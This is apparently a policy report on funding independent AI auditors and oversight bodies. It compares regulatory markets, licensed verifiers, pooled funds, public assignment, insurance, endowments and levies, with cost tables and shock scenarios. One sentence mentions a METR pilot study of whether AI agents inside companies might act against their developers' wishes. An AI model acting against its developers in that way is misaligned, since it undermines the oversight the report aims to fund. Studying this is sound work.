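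1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be measurable, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions, or more general, such as a reasonably low number of accidents involving self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences and show that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. The law requires AI developers to buy oversight from a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. It might, for example, build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions.
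5. The government audits the private regulators and makes sure they meet its goals.

Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the customers. That is a reason to look closely at the customers' freedom to choose, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Developers may choose the most lenient regulator that can keep its licence. Hadfield and Clark's design addresses this by having the government judge private regulators by results. The government can notice that one regulator's clients approve far more fraudulent transactions than another's without understanding every test.

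That answer works for common failures but not for rare ones. Suppose one private regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, while a stricter regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten years, the first regulator would still have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, and the second about 99 per cent. The government would probably see no difference between them, even though one allowed ten times as much risk. It would have to judge them on something more frequent, such as how many deliberately planted faults each one finds, much like the re-checks that helped keep auditors honest in Gujarat.

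A market for overseeing frontier developers would also have very few customers. A private regulator with hundreds of banks as clients could risk annoying one of them, but a regulator whose only clients were two frontier developers might lose half its income if either left. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets won't work or be appropriate in all circumstances.

### Verification organisations in American bills

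Some American legislators have taken up a version of this idea, in which the state licenses "independent verification organisations" to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes where it has got to:

- The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed organisations that audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers.
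- Connecticut enacted a pilot programme in the spring. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five organisations, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court without protecting them completely.
- California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards. It failed this session, separately from the framework for designating verifiers that California passed in September.
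- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

Under these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that audit them. AI Frontiers considers this a central design flaw because an organisation with high standards could lose business.

The FRONTIER Act would have one clear advantage over the White House accord, because federal overseers would receive the auditors' reports. A developer couldn't simply keep an embarrassing report to itself, but it could still look for a more lenient auditor next time.

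Legal protection gives developers more reason to shop around for leniency. If a certificate were likely to save a developer $50 million in lawsuits, the developer could pay a lenient organisation an extra $1 million and still expect to save far more than it spent. A court could reduce this danger by examining how the organisation reached its conclusion instead of simply accepting the certificate.

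Supporters argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition will keep their standards up to date. Dean Ball, who proposed a version of this system that the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation, compares it to bank supervision. But American banks can change supervisors too, and some have done so to escape scrutiny. The argument about expertise is more convincing, but it only supports using private verifiers, not letting developers choose them, since a fund or public agency could hire the same people.

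### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes paying assessors from a fund to which each leading AI company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05 per cent. At the time, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide which assessors were qualified, and choose and pay them. It would also rotate assessors after a set period, so that none spent too long with the same company, and give them a protected way to report interference.

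A developer could no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract. Assessors would instead want more work from the fund, so how strict they were would depend largely on whether the fund's managers valued strictness. Koivula and Tlaie would let industry and civil society advise those managers.

The plan's main weakness is that contributions are voluntary. As with membership dues, the fund would lose the most money if its largest contributor left, so its managers might avoid sending that company their most demanding assessors.

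A compulsory charge would be safer. Koivula and Tlaie instead suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. They cited the fund's outside administrator as a precedent, but the fund has since lost that administrator.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions, because a developer that rents its computers might owe much less than one that builds its own data centres, even if their models need the same amount of testing. The formula would have to count rented computing too.

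### Assignment by a public body

A public body could assign an auditor to each developer, much as researchers assigned auditors to plants in Gujarat. It would keep a list of qualified auditors, rule out those with conflicts of interest, and choose one of the rest at random. The developer would pay a fixed fee to the public body, which would pass it on to the auditor. Neither the developer nor the auditor could negotiate the fee or end the arrangement because of an unwelcome finding.

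The United States nearly tried this for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complicated securities, so that issuers could no longer choose the agency most likely to give a high rating. Congress weakened the plan in the final law, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the problem first. The commission published its study in 2012 but never created the board.

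Opponents could reasonably object that letting the government assign auditors to AI companies gives it too much power. An administration could send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked and a friendly one to a political ally. This is a particular worry in the United States, where, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the government's testing centre have had to report informally to a White House office.

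A public lottery would answer part of this objection, because officials could not choose an auditor for a particular company. They would still control who was on the list, so the law would need to set clear qualifications and let rejected auditors appeal. The lottery would also need enough eligible auditors. If only four firms could test a frontier model and two had recently worked for its developer, only two would be left to draw from. Assignment may therefore be easier to introduce for routine checks of safety procedures than for the most technical tests.

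### Compulsory insurance

All the auditors so far can be badly wrong without having to pay for the damage. AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever assesses the risk has money at stake. An insurer that underestimates a danger could lose far more than the premium it collected.

A law would first set a minimum amount of insurance cover. Before offering a policy, the insurer would examine the developer or hire an auditor to do so. The insurer could charge more for weak controls, require improvements or refuse to cover a particular model. Regular inspections would let it adjust the premium or end the cover if the risk grew.

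Combining insurance with inspection has an old precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. As Koivula and Tlaie explain, this became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. According to Desai, an association of accountants and a company called AIUC have recently combined an established audit of company controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

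However, boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and one explosion didn't usually cause others. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes. If experts' estimates of the annual chance of a $1 billion claim ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected annual loss would range from $100,000 to $10 million. A single fault in a popular model might also harm thousands of customers at once, so an insurer couldn't rely on most of its policies staying free of claims. Koivula and Tlaie, who support a role for insurance, accept that AI risks are difficult to insure because they are systemic and global.

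Even an insurer with perfect information would have too little reason to prevent the worst disasters, because its policies limit how much it pays. For example, a policy might pay at most $1 billion for a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. If an extra $3 million inspection halved that chance for a year, it would reduce the expected damage by $100 million but the insurer's expected payout by only $1 million, which is less than the inspection would cost.

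| | Loss if the catastrophe happens | Expected saving from the inspection | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1 billion | $1 million a year | No |
| Society | $100 billion | $100 million a year | Yes |

The insurer would skip the inspection even though it would be an excellent investment for everyone else. Raising the policy limit would help, but only up to the amount insurers could pay.

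Supporters can reply that insurance doesn't have to cover the whole loss to be useful. American nuclear operators buy roughly $500 million of private cover for each site, and if an accident costs more than that, they all contribute to a shared pool of about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to care about one another's safety, though it would not remove the need for a regulator, just as the government still licenses and inspects insured reactors.

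Unclear liability is a more immediate obstacle. An insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, and Duball notes that this is hard to assess for AI without concrete rules. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. OpenAI faces a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The plaintiffs argue that an AI system's autonomy is no defence. Incidents like the hack may eventually give insurers enough experience to price cover for ordinary hacking and data breaches. Until then, compulsory insurance would work better as a supplement to audits than as a replacement, particularly for catastrophic risks.

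### What existing evaluators accept from AI companies

Several non-profits already try to limit their dependence on the companies they study. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI models can do, has one of the stricter policies. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees. Most of its income comes from philanthropy, and a small part comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

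METR's policy on donations from AI company employees seems to have become stricter. In an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to such donations as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. She also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune" from conflicting incentives, because the companies gave it free access to their models.

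METR still uses a significant amount of this free access for evaluations, research and engineering. Refusing it would be expensive and would still leave METR dependent on the developers, because only they can provide their unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, according to METR's *Why donate?*. Any of them could decline next time, so METR's policy protects its salaries better than its access.

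The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) makes a similar distinction, accepting credits for using frontier developers' models but not the developers' cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the think tank in January 2026 because he thought AI companies should not "grade their own homework", as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) put it. AVERI aims to make outside audits "effective and universal", Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI*.

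AVERI wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years and had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. That would pay for about 14 months with all 14 staff. Its donors included Fathom, which promotes verification organisations, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in auditing and insurance. These two donors have little reason to want AVERI to go easy on AI developers, but they might be disappointed if it concluded that audits didn't work.

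Disclosure can help outsiders judge evaluators that take company money. Epoch AI, a research non-profit, built a difficult mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, but many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not learn this until December 2024. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open. Its *Funders* page now lists donations of at least $70,000, with their dates and sometimes their purpose. Apollo Research, a British evaluator that has tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, has no policy on company money that is as easy to find as METR's, so readers of its evaluations can't readily tell what funding it would refuse.

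The White House accord creates an awkward choice for evaluators like METR. If METR continues to refuse company money, it can't charge any of the six signatories an ordinary fee. It could audit them for free, but its donors would be paying for audits that some of the world's richest companies had promised to arrange. A fee from a public body would fit its current practice, as its European contract shows. With a pooled fund, METR would have to decide whether to accept AI companies' money if someone else controlled it. None of these alternatives will be in place by 31 December, so the companies will probably have to choose from auditors who are willing to take their money directly.

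## How much money is needed, and which mix of sources survives a hostile funder?

An evaluator that refuses AI companies' money has to find funding elsewhere, which gets harder the more it needs. A small region can run a permanent citizens' council for less per year than it costs to employ one skilled AI engineer. A body that tests frontier models needs many such engineers and a lot of computing power, so few donors could support it for long.

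### What citizens' bodies cost

The best-known permanent council belongs to the German-speaking Community of Belgium, a region of about 80,000 people. Its 24 members choose subjects for temporary citizens' panels, each with 25 to 50 residents who work for three to six months. Officials draw the council's members by lot from former panelists. The regional parliament must debate the panels' recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) lists a ban on smartphones in schools among the results.

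*Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025), a study for Luxembourg's parliament, puts the council's fixed costs at about €90,000 a year. Panels add €50,000 to €150,000, which the study describes in one place as a yearly total and in another as the cost of each panel. On either reading, the whole system costs €140,000 to €240,000 a year with one panel a year.

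The Paris Citizens' Assembly, whose 100 members can submit draft resolutions to the city council, has an even smaller budget, but it excludes staff. *Fiche de candidature*, the city's entry for an award in 2022, gives a budget of €40,000 to €50,000 a year and separately lists a full-time secretary-general, a half-time intern and occasional help from other officials. If the secretary-general costs the city €70,000, the total is at least €110,000.

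Even that figure may be too low. Paris pays members about as much as jurors, and El Herfi and colleagues report an allowance of €80 a day or session in France. At that rate, paying 100 people for 11 sessions would cost €88,000. Either many sessions were short or some of the pay came from another budget. The figure also dates from a trial period, after which the city changed how the assembly works.

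Published budgets often leave out free help. Fort Collins, Colorado, paid $150,000 for an assembly, but private support and volunteered staff time brought its value to nearly half a million dollars, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*. A host that lends staff can withdraw them without changing the official budget.

National assemblies cost far more. The French Citizens' Convention on Climate cost €5.9 million for 150 members, or about €39,000 each, including €2.1 million for facilitators, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. A later French convention on the end of life cost €4.2 million. A citizens' council in the Austrian region of Vorarlberg costs €10,000 to €30,000, mainly because it meets for only a day and a half.

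Because of that range, a hostile funder can easily weaken an assembly without closing it. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, recommends at least four full days of deliberation. If a funder paid for only two, members would have less time to question the experts and would depend more on whoever wrote their briefing.

A global assembly need not cost more than a national one. The evaluation report *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* describes a 2021 assembly of 100 people from around the world, who deliberated for 68 hours over 11 weeks. At the French cost per member, an assembly of that size would cost €3.9 million, although interpreting would raise the cost and meeting online would lower it. A standing body that held one large assembly on AI every year would therefore need roughly €5 million to €6 million a year, plus the cost of a small secretariat.

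### What a testing body costs

No standard budget exists for a body that tests AI models, so the one below is an invented example. It uses Thomas's figure for the cost of an AI engineer.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI engineers | 20 at $1 million each | $20m |
| Other staff | 15 at $200,000 each | $3m |
| Computing | 10 models at $500,000 each | $5m |
| Offices, security and legal advice | | $2m |
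| Total | | $30m |

The computing figure assumes that the body runs each model on 1,000 tasks, ten times each, at $50 per attempt. Long tasks could easily cost $500 per attempt, which would bring computing alone to $50 million.

Salaries could be lower. AVERI's plan to employ 14 people for two years on $13 million works out to about $464,000 per person per year, including costs other than salaries. At that rate, 35 staff would cost about $16 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year, is much larger than the body in this example.

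### How much capital would pay for it permanently?

To fund itself from investments indefinitely, a body must spend no more each year than they earn above inflation. If they earn 4 per cent above inflation, a body that spends $30 million a year needs an endowment of $750 million ($30 million ÷ 0.04). The Belgian council would need only €6 million, based on the higher figure for its annual cost, €240,000. One wealthy donor could provide that. Holding a French-style convention every year would require an endowment of about €148 million.

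With less capital, the money eventually runs out. If the body pays its bills at the end of each year, the number of years the money lasts is −ln(1 − capital × return ÷ spending) ÷ ln(1 + return). The table shows this number for a body that spends $30 million a year, rising with inflation.

| Starting capital | Investments only match inflation | 2 per cent above inflation | 4 per cent above inflation |
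|---|---|---|---|
| $90m | 3.0 years | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |
| $150m | 5.0 years | 5.3 years | 5.7 years |
| $300m | 10.0 years | 11.3 years | 13.0 years |
| $500m | 16.7 years | 20.5 years | 28.0 years |
| $750m | 25.0 years | 35.0 years | No limit |

Investment returns add little to a small trust, because it spends its capital before the capital can grow. They help a large trust much more, but only if the forecast is right. An endowment that would last indefinitely at a 4 per cent return would run out in 35 years at 2 per cent.

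Rising salaries are another risk. If AI engineers' pay made the body's costs rise 3 percentage points faster than inflation every year, $750 million would last only about 30 years, even with the higher return. The trustees would have to start with a lower draw or let the body gradually shrink.

An endowment can also make an overseer dependent on the AI industry if it holds the industry's shares. Suppose 30 per cent of the $750 million is in shares of AI companies, which is quite possible for a fund that tracks the American market. Publishing a finding that cut the value of those shares by 10 per cent would cost the body $22.5 million, or nine months' budget. The trustees could avoid this by excluding AI companies and their main suppliers, although the endowment might earn less.

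### A levy on capital spending

A small levy could raise the same income without anyone giving up $750 million. The following calculation is an illustration, not a proposal. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital projects in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). At the top of that range, a charge of 0.01 per cent would raise $74 million:

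- Amazon, spending $220 billion, would pay $22.0 million.
- Alphabet, spending $205 billion, would pay $20.5 million.
- Microsoft, spending $170 billion, would pay $17.0 million.
- Meta, spending $145 billion, would pay $14.5 million.

That is well over twice what the testing body needs, so a rate of about 0.004 per cent would be enough. A one-off charge of only about 0.1 per cent of one year's spending would cover the full endowment. But the base would include spending on Amazon's warehouses and, as with the proposed fund for assessors, would have to be adjusted for rented computing.

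A fixed rate would also make the budget unstable. Chang (2026) reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that the four companies' spending in 2026 was nearly three times what it was two years earlier. Fitzgerald's figures imply that they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so the same 0.01 per cent would have raised only $25 million that year. A body that expanded with the boom would have to lay off two-thirds of its staff if spending fell back to its 2024 level.

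Legislators can avoid this with a formula budget: a fixed total, here $30 million adjusted for inflation, shared in proportion to spending.

### Four designs under the same shocks

The next comparison gives the $30 million body four possible sources of income and applies the same shocks to each, one at a time. The assumptions are:

- The spend-down trust holds $150 million and relies on one founder for anything more. The full endowment holds $750 million. Nobody can take money back from either, and their investments normally earn 4 per cent above inflation.
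- The levy has a formula budget of $30 million, which the four companies pay at the start of each year. The law caps their combined bill at 0.006 per cent of their capital spending. The body has no savings.
- The fourth design adds a $60 million reserve to the same levy. An independent trustee keeps it in safe short-term bonds that match inflation.
- The hostile government repeals the levy but cannot seize money held in trust.
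- The largest payer leaves without paying its bill for that year. For the levy, this is Amazon.
- In the downturn, capital spending halves. The investments of the trust and the endowment immediately lose 30 per cent, then earn 4 per cent above inflation again. The founder adds nothing.
- The body doesn't reduce its spending unless the table says so.

| Shock | Spend-down trust | Full endowment | Formula levy | Levy with reserve |
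|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder stops paying | Lasts 5.7 years | No limit | No founder to lose | No founder to lose |
| A hostile government repeals the levy | No direct effect | No limit | Lasts up to 1 year | Lasts 2 to 3 years |
| The largest payer leaves | Lasts 5.7 years, because the founder is the only payer | No limit | 30 per cent short for one year, then back to full income | Full budget, with $51m left in reserve |
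| Industry downturn | Lasts 3.8 years | Lasts 31 years at $30m a year, or indefinitely at $21m | 26 per cent short every year | Full budget for 7.7 years |

The endowment is the strongest financially, but it requires 12.5 times as much capital as the reserve.

The formula levy can absorb the loss of a payer. If Amazon left, each of the others would pay 42 per cent more, which is still within the cap. The downturn is harder to absorb because the cap limits the levy to $22.2 million. Removing the cap would in theory make up the shortfall, but it would double the rate just as companies were looking for savings, and they would probably lobby to repeal the levy.

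A reserve fixes the levy's short-term weaknesses fairly cheaply. If Amazon's exit and the downturn happened together, the levy could raise only $15.6 million a year, and the $60 million reserve would cover the gap for about four years. A determined government is the only shock in the table that the body could not withstand for long at full spending. But if the body halved its spending to $15 million a year, the reserve would last four years, the length of an American presidential term.

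Legislators would have to build the reserve before the body needed it. An extra $6 million a year would take ten years to reach $60 million, and after two years the body would have saved less than five months' spending. A one-off charge of 0.008 per cent on the four companies' 2026 capital spending would raise the whole amount at once.

The table also assumes that the body's leaders want to keep working. A government that can replace them, as at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, could leave the reserve untouched and still leave the staff with nothing to do. The trustee should have a legal duty to release a fixed amount every quarter after a repeal, and somebody outside the government should be able to sue if the body stops its work.

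### A body that nobody can defund is hard to correct

The same protections would help a body that deserved to lose its money. An endowed testing institute might keep using obsolete tests, pay its leaders too much or pursue a grudge against one company, and its critics could complain for decades without affecting its income. The donors' instructions can also become outdated, as Meta found when its trust could pay only for reviewing content on Facebook and Instagram.

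Annual budgets are a crude solution to this, because funders who can use them to correct a failing body can also use them to punish an honest one. A small budget doesn't protect a body from such punishment. El Herfi and colleagues report that the 2024 elections put the future of Brussels' permanent climate assembly in doubt. A minister from the green party Ecolo had led the project, and the government had not yet fully established the assembly. Mehr Demokratie's *When sortition becomes an institution* points out that the Belgian council has a firmer position, with a parliamentary decree and a dedicated budget. But the parliament that receives the council's recommendations could still repeal the decree.

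There is a good democratic argument for preferring the levy with a reserve to the endowment, even if somebody offered to pay for both. A legislature could eventually close the body by repealing the levy, but it would have to defend that decision for two or three years while the staff, paid from the reserve, continued to publish. If voters agreed with the legislature, the body would close, whereas they might never be able to close one with a full endowment.

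### Sunset reviews, accounts and audits

A sunset review requires legislators to decide by a fixed date whether a body should continue. If staff become cautious in the six months before each decision, annual reviews affect half their working time, while reviews every ten years affect 5 per cent of it.

It is also safer for an established overseer to continue unless the legislature votes to change or close it. Copenhagen set up its climate assembly for three annual cycles, from 2024 to 2026, and left any continuation to a separate decision, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Permanent citizens' assemblies worldwide*. The assembly therefore ends if politicians do nothing, which is sensible for an experiment. The review should take place at least two years before any funding ends, so that a body that loses its review still has time to finish and publish its work.

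An endowed private body needs a different kind of review because legislators don't control its money. The founder could require an independent panel to examine the body every ten years, with power to replace the trustees or transfer the endowment to another institution with the same purpose. The founder should not choose the panel or be able to get any of the money back. The founder could also appoint an enforcer, which Meta did not do, to take the trustees to court if necessary.

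Published accounts would let outsiders notice problems between reviews. They should include each payer's share, the leaders' pay, the value of the reserve and how many months it would last. A hostile funder would also learn from them exactly how long it had to wait for the reserve to run out. But a large funder can often get this information anyway, as Meta does through monthly accounts from its trust, so secrecy mainly disadvantages the public.

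A large published reserve may also tempt politicians to take it or companies to demand a refund. A legal ceiling of two years' spending would help. Any surplus above it could reduce the next levy, much as the European Commission already deducts its surplus from platforms' fees.

An outside auditor can check that the money went where the accounts say it did, but a financial audit would not reveal bad testing. To detect that, a second laboratory could repeat a random sample of the tests, much as engineering colleges re-checked pollution readings in Gujarat. In the $30 million example, repeating a tenth of the tests would cost about $500,000 in computing, plus staff time. Neither the body nor the companies it tests should choose the auditor or the laboratory. A national audit office could appoint both and publish their reports, without having any power over the body's next budget.
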